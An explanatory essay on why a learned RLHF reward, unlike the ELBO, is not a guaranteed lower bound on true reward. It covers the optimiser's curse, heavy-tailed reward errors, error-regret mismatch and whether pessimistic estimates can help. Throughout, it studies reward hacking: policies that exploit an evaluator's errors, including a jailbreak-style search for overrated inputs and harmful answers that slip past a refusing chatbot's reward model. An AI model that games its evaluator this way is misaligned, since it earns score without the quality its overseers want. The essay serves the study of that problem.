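# Why a learned reward is not a lower bound like the ELBO, and whether pessimistic estimates can make it one

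## Variational bounds, reward models and the analogy between them

Machine-learning researchers maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO) as a substitute for the probability that their model gives to the data when they cannot compute that probability. The ELBO comes from variational inference, a family of methods that turn an intractable probability calculation into an optimisation problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to produce responses that people prefer, also relies on a substitute. People cannot judge every response that a model produces in training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a limited set of human judgements, and then train the language model to score well on it.

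The ELBO and a learned reward are both optimised as substitutes for another quantity, and they are related in an exact mathematical sense. The ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood, so whatever value an optimiser reaches, the log-likelihood is at least that high. A learned reward has no such guarantee, so a bad response can still score well. Researchers have tried to provide one by making reward estimates deliberately pessimistic, and how far that can work depends on exactly what each quantity bounds.

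### Why the ELBO is a lower bound

A latent-variable model explains each observation x through a hidden cause z. For a picture of a handwritten digit, z might stand for the digit the writer meant and the slant of the hand. The model draws z from a prior p(z), then draws x from p(x|z). The probability it gives to x adds up all the ways in which x could have arisen:

p(x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x|z)

(an integral, if z is continuous). Training means adjusting the model's parameters to raise log p(x), the log-likelihood, over the whole dataset. When z has many dimensions and a neural network computes p(x|z), there is no efficient way to compute the sum. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because the posterior p(z|x) = p(x,z)/p(x) has the same p(x) in its denominator. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, point out that the joint probability p(x,z) is easy to compute, so knowing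 either the likelihood or the posterior would give the other, but for deep models neither is available.

Variational inference uses an approximation q(z|x) in place of the exact posterior. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, in which a single neural network, called the inference network, takes any data point x and outputs the parameters of q, such as the mean and variance of a Gaussian.

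Now take any q at all. Since log p(x) does not depend on z, averaging it over draws of z from q leaves it unchanged. Writing p(x) as p(x,z)/p(z|x), then multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) inside the logarithm, gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x,z)/q(z|x)] + E_q[log q(z|x)/p(z|x)]

The first term is the ELBO. It contains only the joint probability and q, both of which one can compute. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from the true posterior, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. So

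log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior).

The bound holds because a KL divergence cannot be negative. Since log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, the posterior p satisfies −KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(p/q) ≤ Σ q (p/q − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only when q equals p. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, in *Variational Inference* (2016), note that the original literature derived the bound from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. That derivation is shorter but gives only the inequality, while the decomposition above also gives the size of the gap.

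A small example makes this concrete. Let z be 0 or 1 with prior probability 0.5 each, and suppose that the observed x has probability 0.8 if z = 1 and 0.2 if z = 0. Then p(x) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and log p(x) = −0.693 (logarithms are natural throughout). The posterior probability of z = 1 is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Here is what happens for several choices of q:

| q(z = 1) | ELBO | KL gap | Sum |
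|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.525 | 0.832 | −0.693 |
| 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.223 | −0.693 |
| 0.8 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 1.0 | −0.916 | 0.223 | −0.693 |

Choosing q = 0.5 ignores the observation, while choosing q = 1 treats its cause as certain. These errors are in opposite directions but lower the ELBO by the same amount. No choice of q raises the ELBO above −0.693.

The ELBO is an average over z, and the bound applies only to that average. In practice, one often estimates the ELBO from a single draw of z, which can give a value above the true log-likelihood. With q = 0.5, a draw of z = 1 gives an estimate of log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223, well above log p(x), while a draw of z = 0 gives −1.609, below it. The mean of the estimates is −0.916, which is below log p(x), as the bound requires. Also, a rising ELBO need not mean a better model. Moving q from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the ELBO by 0.223 but leaves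 log p(x) unchanged.

The ELBO is convenient as a training objective because the inequality holds for every setting of the generative model and the inference network, and therefore at every step of training. Kingma and Welling note that maximising it both approximately maximises the likelihood and brings q closer to the posterior. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) describes the ELBO as a conservative estimate of the log-likelihood, which is why practitioners sometimes use it to judge how well a model fits.

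One more way of writing the ELBO will be useful. Splitting the joint probability into prior and likelihood gives

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term rewards values of z that explain the data well, and the second charges for moving away from the prior.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In RLHF, x usually denotes the prompt and y the response. The policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a distribution over responses to a prompt. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant paradigm for aligning language models with human preferences. It divides RLHF into the usual three stages, in which developers fine-tune a model on good example answers, train a reward model, and then optimise the policy against that reward model.

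The human data are comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To get from choices to scores one needs a model of how people choose, and the common one is due to Bradley and Terry (1952). It assumes that each response has a true reward r*(x,y), which nobody observes, and that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

exp r*(x,y₁) / [exp r*(x,y₁) + exp r*(x,y₂)] = σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)),

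where σ is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 a 73% preference, a difference of 2 an 88% preference. The learned reward r̂ is a neural network, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices, which comes to minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)), with y_w the winner of each pair and y_l the loser.

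That formula uses only differences between rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt, and a different number for the next prompt, would leave the predicted choices unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two rewards induce the same preference distribution if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. More data cannot determine the added constant, so researchers fix it by convention. Some centre the scores on zero over the dataset. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead shift each reward model so that the starting policy's average reward is zero.

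The claim that r̂ lies below r* is meaningful only if both rewards are measured from the same zero point for the prompt in question. Log-likelihoods have no such arbitrary offset, because probabilities must sum to one.

The existence of a single true reward r* is an assumption. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that annotators in two well-known RLHF projects agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time, and that such disagreement makes a ground truth for the reward model problematic. Most of the theory assumes a true reward anyway, to define what the learned reward is supposed to estimate.

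### Optimising the policy

Given r̂, the standard objective is

maximise over π: E_π[r̂(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts, and the KL coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from it. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves the variety of its responses. Korbak and colleagues emphasize that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

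The objective has an exact solution. Collect both terms into one logarithm, and the objective becomes −β E_π[log π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β))]. The denominator is not a probability distribution, but dividing it by its sum over responses, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β), makes it one. Call the result π*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive, so the objective is maximised at π = π*. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and shows that the maximiser is unique. Fan also cautions that the algorithms laboratories use in practice optimise approximations to this objective, so a trained policy need not equal π*.

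Suppose there are two possible responses, equally likely under π_ref, and r̂ favours the first by log 4 ≈ 1.386, which is an 80% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the first response odds of 4 to 1, or probability 0.8. With β = 0.5, the odds are 16 to 1. With β = 0.1, they are 4¹⁰ to 1, more than a million to one, although the evidence for the first response is still only an 80% preference. A small β therefore makes the policy act on r̂ almost as if it were exact. The unidentified constant f(x) does not affect the policy, because adding it to every reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

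The same objective applies when the scores come from something other than a reward model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes scalar reward models from deterministic verifiers, which check a response against a reference answer, and from language models that act as judges. All three count as evaluators here because they supply the score that the policy is trained to increase. Fan likewise treats the source of the reward as the only thing that changes.

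Best-of-N sampling optimises against a reward model without training the policy. It draws N responses from the starting policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues compute the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the starting policy as log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.8 nats (the unit of KL when logarithms are natural) for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. KL is a convenient measure of optimisation within one method but a poor one for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning in their experiments moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-N did for a comparable effect.

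### Over-optimisation and the gold reward model

Optimising an imperfect r̂ can lead to over-optimisation, in which further optimisation raises the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define over-optimisation more narrowly, requiring the true reward to strictly decrease. The wider definition is more useful here, because optimisation that improves only r̂ is a problem even if the true reward does not fall. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the effect is especially marked when the reward model was trained on little preference data.

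Observing it directly is expensive, because every measurement of true reward needs new human labels, and small differences need a great many. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimise against a small model and measure the gold score at every stage. Aouad and colleagues recreated this setup with current models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, learned rewards of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons drawn from 1,000 prompts.

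The simulation allows exact measurement, but its gold model is itself a neural network that developers fitted to human choices, and it makes mistakes. A policy that improves according to the gold model may not improve according to a person. Such experiments can establish how a learned reward departs from the source of its labels, but not how far that source departs from what people want.

### The KL-regularised objective as an ELBO

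Set the two objectives side by side:

ELBO: E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

RLHF: E_π[r̂(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The response sits where the latent variable was, the reference policy where the prior was, and the reward where the log-likelihood was. In both cases an optimiser pushes on a tractable stand-in. Korbak and colleagues show that the resemblance is an identity. They introduce a binary variable O, with O = 1 meaning "optimal", and define its probability given a response as exp(r(y)), for a reward r that is never positive. With β = 1, Jensen's inequality then gives

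log p(O = 1) = log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) ≥ E_π[r(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective, and it is an ELBO on the log-probability of optimality. The gap between that log-probability and the bound is KL(π ‖ π*), so π* now appears as a Bayesian posterior, the reference model conditioned on the response being optimal. In their illustration, r(y) is the log-probability that a text y is inoffensive. Then p(O = 1) is the probability that a random text from the reference model is inoffensive, and the ideal policy is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

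The earlier numbers still apply if two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, have rewards log 0.8 = −0.223 and log 0.2 = −1.609. The log-probability of optimality is then −0.693. A policy that stays at the reference gives a lower bound of −0.916. A policy that chooses the first response with probability 0.8 gives −0.693, so its bound is exact.

Both restrictions in the proof are easy to lift. For other values of β, the reward is divided by β, and the bound applies to the objective divided by β. If some rewards are positive, they can be shifted. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021), which uses the same technique for robots, subtracts the maximum reward before exponentiating, so that no probability exceeds 1. In the example, this changes the rewards to 0 and −1.386 and the log-probability of optimality to −0.470, while the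 optimal policy stays at 0.8. The "probability of optimality" therefore has no absolute meaning, since both it and its bound depend on where the zero of the reward is set.

The construction belongs to an older research programme, control as inference, which Levine (2018) sets out in general form in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. He shows that a version of reinforcement learning with an entropy term is equivalent to exact inference when the dynamics are deterministic and to variational inference when they are stochastic. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), exact inference under stochastic dynamics produces risk-seeking policies. Plain text generation does not have this problem, because the next state is always the existing text with the chosen token appended.

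Korbak and colleagues find the Bayesian reading attractive because it separates two ways of failing: misdescribing the behaviour one wants, and describing it correctly but approximating it badly. The gap KL(π ‖ π*) measures only bad approximation. Among the limitations of their argument, they acknowledge that they took the reward model as given, and that a reward model is always a proxy which a policy can exploit.

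The algebra still holds when r̂ replaces r, but the objective then bounds the log-probability of optimality as r̂ defines it. The true reward r* does not appear in the identity, so whether a learned reward resembles an ELBO depends on how r̂ relates to r*. A learned reward differs from the ELBO in two ways. First, the ELBO errs only downwards, whereas the reward error ε = r̂ − r* can have either sign. A pessimistic reward, which is lowered where the evaluator is uncertain, is an attempt to push ε below zero. Second, variational training updates the inference network together with the generative model, whereas developers usually leave the reward model as it was when the policy started to change, or update it late.

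## Direction of error: a guaranteed lower bound against errors of unknown sign

### What a high ELBO guarantees

If a variational autoencoder reaches an ELBO of −90 nats on an image, the log-likelihood of that image under the model is at least −90 nats, however poor the inference network is. A low ELBO is much less informative, because the model may fit badly, or it may fit well while q is far from the posterior. A model with a higher ELBO than another doesn't necessarily have a higher likelihood, since the other model may have a wider gap between its ELBO and its log-likelihood.

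The guarantee covers the exact ELBO, but practitioners estimate it from samples. An estimate from a single draw can exceed the log-likelihood, as in the earlier example with two possible causes. Averaging many draws brings the estimate close to the exact value. But a developer who trains a hundred models and keeps the one with the highest noisy estimate will tend to pick a model whose estimate is too high.

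The ELBO can also rise while the likelihood falls. In that example, log p(x) was −0.693, and a q that gave each cause probability 0.5 had an ELBO of −0.916. Suppose training changes the probability of x from 0.8 under one cause and 0.2 under the other to 0.45 under both. The posterior probability of each cause becomes 0.5, so q matches the posterior exactly, and the ELBO and the log-likelihood both equal log 0.45 = −0.799. The log-likelihood has fallen, and the whole gain in the ELBO came from closing the gap between them. When the ELBO rises, the log-likelihood can never fall by more than the old gap, here 0.223, because the new log-likelihood is at least the new ELBO, which is above the old ELBO.

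A high likelihood is also not always worth having. If we replace 99% of a good image model's output with random noise, the new model still gives every real image at least 1% of its former probability. The log-likelihood therefore falls by at most log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, which is tiny if the log-likelihood of an image runs to thousands of nats, yet a user would see noise 99% of the time. Korbak and colleagues start from a related problem with language models: a model that fits its training text well also reproduces what is offensive or false in it.

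### The sign of the reward error

Averaging the reward error, ε = r̂ − r*, over the responses that a policy π produces, and rearranging, gives a formula for the true reward that one can set beside the formula for the log-likelihood:

log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior)

E_π[r*] = E_π[r̂] − E_π[ε]

Both are exact, but the KL term is never negative, while the average error E_π[ε] can have either sign. Computing that error would require the true reward.

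The difference matters most for changes during training. When the ELBO rises, the log-likelihood can still fall, but by no more than the initial gap between them. A learned reward gives no such limit. If it rises by 10, its average error may have risen by 15, in which case the policy's average true reward has fallen by 5.

Korbak and colleagues' bound doesn't help with this, since with a learned reward it bounds only the log-probability of optimality that r̂ defines. To see how that relates to the true reward, take β = 1, let p* be the probability of optimality that r* defines, and let π_true be the policy that would be optimal for r*. Then

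log p*(O = 1) = E_π[r̂] − KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[ε] + KL(π ‖ π_true).

The first two terms on the right are the objective that RLHF maximises. This objective is a lower bound on log p* only if E_π[ε] is no larger than KL(π ‖ π_true), and the training procedure does not ensure that.

Even a valid bound would guarantee less here than in a variational autoencoder, where training changes p(x) itself, so raising the ELBO can raise the likelihood. The log-probability of optimality depends only on the reward and the reference policy. Neither changes as the policy trains, so raising the objective can only narrow the gap between it and that log-probability.

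Take the two equally likely responses from before, with learned rewards −0.223 and −1.609, and suppose the true rewards are the other way round. The errors in the learned rewards are then +1.386 and −1.386, which average to zero under the reference policy. The optimal policy for r̂ chooses the first response with probability 0.8. Its bound is exact, as before, and its average learned reward rises from −0.916 to −0.500. But its average error is 0.8 × 1.386 − 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.832, so its average true reward is −1.332, below the untrained policy's −0.916.

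Neither response's error changed during training. The policy moved towards the response with the positive error because that response had the higher score.

### The optimiser's curse

The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, when the evaluator's estimate of every option is unbiased, meaning right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should still expect its true value to be lower than that estimate. The option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high.

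The proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

r̂_i − r*_i ≥ r̂_i − r*_j ≥ r̂_j − r*_j.

The left inequality holds because j is truly at least as good as i, and the right one holds because i's estimate is at least as high as j's. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages to zero, since which option is truly best doesn't depend on the noise. So the overstatement of the chosen option averages to zero or more.

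In Smith and Winkler's simplest case there are three options, all truly worth 0, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With four options it averages 1.03, and with ten 1.54. Equal options are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate them. If the true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ, the overstatement shrinks as Δ grows. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported, because the paper's simulation contained an error. The figures below come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

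| Spacing Δ | Expected overstatement | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Overstatement is different from regret, and they differ most in the top row. The three options there are equal, so no other choice would have been better and regret is zero, but the estimate is still too high by 0.85 on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies the same problem in randomised experiments. It treats correcting the winner's estimated value and avoiding regret as separate objectives, and shows that the best correction depends on which objective the decision-maker has.

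Correlation between the errors reduces the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each of whose estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time, because at least one of the two is. If the errors are always equal, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. Similarly, optimising against a reward model exploits only the part of its error that differs between responses to the same prompt.

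*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, which also gives the ELBO. The ELBO is a lower bound because the logarithm is concave. Taking a maximum is convex, so the average of the highest estimate lies above the highest of the average estimates, which biases the score of a selected response upward.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with a prior belief about how good the options are likely to be, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the noise model are correct. Ben-Haim objects by asking where those distributions would come from, which is hard to answer for a reward model.

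### A limit on the overstatement

How bad can the curse get when someone draws K responses and keeps the highest-scoring one? If the errors have thin enough tails, there is a simple answer. Call an error sub-Gaussian with variance parameter v if, for every number λ,

E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2).

A normal error with mean 0 and variance v meets this with equality, and any sub-Gaussian error has tails no fatter than a normal distribution's. Write M for the largest of the K errors. For any positive λ,

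exp(λ E[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ Σ_k E[exp(λε_k)] ≤ K exp(λ²v/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality again. The second holds because the largest term in a sum of positive numbers is no bigger than the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where

E[M] ≤ √(2v log K).

The selected response's error is at most M, so its expected overstatement has the same limit. This holds whether or not the K errors are independent.

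Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for the average score of several evaluators, with a single evaluator as a special case. They add a constant for any offset the evaluator gives to every response to the prompt. They also give a version that holds with probability 1 − δ, in which log(K/δ) replaces log K. They show that the limit on regret is twice as large, at 2√(2v log K). The factor of two arises because the chosen response may have a large positive error while the best one has a large negative error.

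With v = 1, the limit on overstatement is 2.15 for K = 10, compared with the 1.54 that Smith and Winkler found for equal options and normal errors. The limit rises to 3.72 for K = 1,000 and 4.69 for K = 60,000, so drawing 6,000 times as many responses only a little more than doubles it. The limit on regret is less useful. It is 7.4 for K = 1,000, but if true rewards are also normal with variance 1, the best of 1,000 responses is only about 3.2 better than average.

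With this result, one can subtract √(2v log K) and the offset from the winning score to get a figure that doesn't exceed the true reward on average, but only if v and the offset are known and the sub-Gaussian condition holds for the responses actually searched. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches in which each proposal depends on earlier scores, provided that the condition still holds given the search's full history. That condition is hard to meet, because a search that uses earlier scores to find phrases the evaluator overrates will propose responses whose errors are positive on average, which violates it.

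### A Gaussian example

RLHF shifts a whole distribution instead of picking from a list, but a case with normal distributions can be solved exactly. Suppose r* and ε are independent under the reference policy, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator is then unbiased, and half the variance in its scores is noise.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales. With β = 0.5, the factor is exp(2r*) × exp(2ε). Multiplying a standard normal density by exp(2u) and rescaling gives a normal density with mean 2 and the same variance, because −u²/2 + 2u = −(u − 2)²/2 + 2. So the mean true reward and the mean error both rise from 0 to 2, and the mean learned reward rises to 4. Shifting a standard normal by m adds m²/2 nats of KL, so each shift adds 2 nats, for a total of 4. With a perfect reward, the same 4 nats would have raised the mean of r* to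 √8 ≈ 2.83.

For general β, the learned reward reaches 2/β, the true reward 1/β, and the KL 1/β². The true reward therefore equals the square root of the KL and keeps rising as β falls, so over-optimisation in Aouad and colleagues' narrow sense never happens. However, the learned reward overstates the true reward by 1/β, which grows just as fast as the true reward itself.

At β = 0.5, the KL penalty cancels the entire gain in true reward, so the true value of the regularised objective is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, the same as for the untrained policy. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction reduces this loss. Because signal and noise have equal variance, a response with learned reward r̂ has an expected true reward of r̂/2. Optimising r̂/2 instead of r̂ gives a true reward of 1 at 1 nat, and so a true objective of 0.5, compared with 1 for a policy trained on a perfect reward. Halving the reward is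 the same as doubling β, so the correction limits how far the policy moves towards highly ranked responses but leaves the ranking unchanged.

The result in this example depends heavily on the error being independent of the true reward. Suppose instead that the error has variance 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with the true reward, so that the evaluator tends to overrate poor responses and underrate good ones. The learned reward still has variance 2. With β = 0.5, the policy again reaches a learned reward of 4 at 4 nats, but the error rises by 5 and the true reward falls by 1. Someone who saw only the learned reward and the KL could not distinguish this case from the first.

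### Heavy-tailed errors

Normal errors also make optimisation safer because very large ones are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when large errors are less rare. It defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are examples.

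They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, which increases the average reward by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability increased, and for a heavy-tailed distribution this goes to zero as t grows.

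Suppose scores above t have probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, and take c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. The policy then produces such a score once in 100,000 responses, compared with once in 10¹⁸ for the reference policy. This raises its average learned reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats from the reference policy. In the Gaussian example, the same gain would require a KL divergence of 25 nats.

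A KL this small leaves the policy almost identical to the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes, and the whole gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit. The Gaussian example meets these conditions.

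The positive result depends on independence and can fail if that assumption is weakened even slightly. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is standard normal, and the evaluator's scores are noisy for responses with true reward between −1 and 1 but exact for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that as the score threshold rises, the average true reward of the responses above it approaches 0. Working through the example gives 1 instead, because the better responses within the noisy range need smaller errors to pass the threshold, but their conclusion that more selection stops producing better responses still holds.

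Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They then searched for unusually high-scoring inputs with an optimisation method from jailbreaking research. A policy that used the best input they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 in reward for 13 nats of KL divergence.

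That is mildly reassuring, but such a search covers a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of true reward, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed would not occur. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true reward are dependent, in that responses that exploit the evaluator also tend to be bad. Bounding the learned reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure but would not remove the dependence.

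### Small average error and large regret

Reward models are trained to be accurate on average over their training data, but the policy then produces responses that differ from that data. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (ICML 2025) call the resulting problem error–regret mismatch, in which a reward model has low error on the training data but the policy that is optimal under it has high regret.

Suppose that harmful answers in one odd style make up 0.1% of the data, and that the learned reward is correct about everything else but rates these answers just above the best answer. Its average error is about 0.1% of the range of rewards, which would pass most tests, yet a policy that maximises it produces only harmful answers. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests, but whose reward model was trained on almost no harmful answers with cat emojis in place of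 the spaces.

They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with average error below some tolerance leads to a policy with regret below some limit L (as a fraction of the worst possible regret). Any distribution that gives every response some probability is safe for a small enough tolerance. But for a single prompt, their theorem allows a tolerance of only L/√2 times the probability of the rarest response. With a million equally likely responses and L = 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00000007 of the reward range. They show that no general condition could be looser by more than a factor of √2.

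With a fixed tolerance, the results are negative. A data distribution is unsafe if it gives the full set of responses some bad policy can produce a total probability below the tolerance. In some problems, every distribution is unsafe. For instance, if the tolerance is 1% and there are more than a hundred bad policies, no two of which share a response, then at least one policy's responses must have a total probability below 1%. A KL penalty of fixed strength changes the thresholds but does not remove the problem.

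These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model passes the accuracy test, even if no real training run would produce that model. Fluri and colleagues describe their results as weak evidence that basic alignment techniques are not ready for high-stakes use, and note that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The results do show that accuracy on the data cannot by itself bound E_π[ε], because that error is averaged under π rather than under the data distribution. This mismatch cannot arise in the ELBO, where the KL gap is an average under q, the distribution that training adjusts.

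### Errors that do little harm

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect of an error depends on how the policy learns, so treating every positive error as a threat, as we have so far, is too coarse. They study policy gradient methods, the standard family in RLHF, which repeatedly adjust the policy in the direction that raises its average reward fastest.

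Their theory makes three simplifications. There is only one prompt. The policy is a linear softmax, meaning that each response has a fixed list of features and its log-probability, before rescaling, is a weighted sum of them. And the gradients are exact, where real training estimates them from samples. In the easiest case, in which no two responses share features, the log-probability of a response y before rescaling grows at the rate

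π(y) × (r̂(y) − E_π[r̂]).

A response gains ground if it scores above the policy's current average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

If a response scores below the initial average, training generally won't make it more probable, so exactly how low it scores matters little unless it is really the best response. A wrong score also has little effect on training if the response is very improbable to begin with.

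The second of these seems to contradict Fluri and colleagues, for whom a rare, overrated response is what ruins the policy. But the two results assume different amounts of optimisation. Fluri and colleagues assume that the policy reaches the optimum of its objective. Shang and colleagues consider training for a limited time, and the initial probability their guarantee permits for such a response shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. A rare flaw may therefore be harmless in a short training run but ruin the result of a long one, or of best-of-N sampling with enough samples to find it.

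Some errors even help. Suppose the best response has true reward 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.2, and everything else has reward −1. The average reward is −0.62. By the formula above, the best response grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016 and the mediocre one at 0.2 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28, over seventeen times as fast. The policy therefore shifts toward the mediocre response, and once nearly all its probability is there, the gradient almost vanishes. If the evaluator instead wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response is above average, so the policy shifts directly toward it.

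Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start, and their simulations with these reward values show the same pattern. The error that helps is an underestimate. Overestimating a bad but common response, by giving it a mediocre score, can stall training even when that score is too low for the response to win in the end. These results give some support to pessimism, although underestimating the best response would clearly do damage.

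They tested the idea on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose answers had to satisfy two formatting constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a point only if both were. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases partial credit worked better even though the starting probabilities were unequal, so those probabilities don't fully explain which reward works better.

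Shang and colleagues' larger experiment was about how to choose a reward model. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which the reward model scores the preferred response highest. They modified it so that a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error when all the dispreferred responses score below the policy's average, since training should not make those responses more likely. They trained each of four small language models three times against each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model as the true reward.

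The modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, which suggests that errors on those responses were not the main reason accuracy predicts the gain poorly. Even the improved correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. A developer who picks the reward model with the best test score therefore still has little idea how much of the reward a policy later earns from it will be true reward.

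## Evaluators that stay fixed or lag behind the policy they score

A reward model's errors on its test data are a poor guide to its errors later in training, because by then the policy produces different responses. Similarly, a variational autoencoder's inference network can fall behind because the posterior it has to approximate shifts every time the generative model changes. But a lagging inference network does a different kind of damage from a lagging reward model.

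### The two training loops

In one step of ordinary variational training, the program draws a batch of data, the inference network outputs q(z|x) for each data point, and the program draws a z from each q. The program then estimates the ELBO and updates both networks' parameters to raise it.

RLHF trains the reward model and the policy in separate loops. In the standard procedure, as *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes it, developers first train the reward model on preferences between responses that did not come from the current policy. They then update the policy many times with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method, and may go back to collect new comparisons.

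In the autoencoder, the encoder and decoder both maximize the ELBO. Every update to either network raises this lower bound on the log-likelihood, unless sampling noise or too large a step prevents it.

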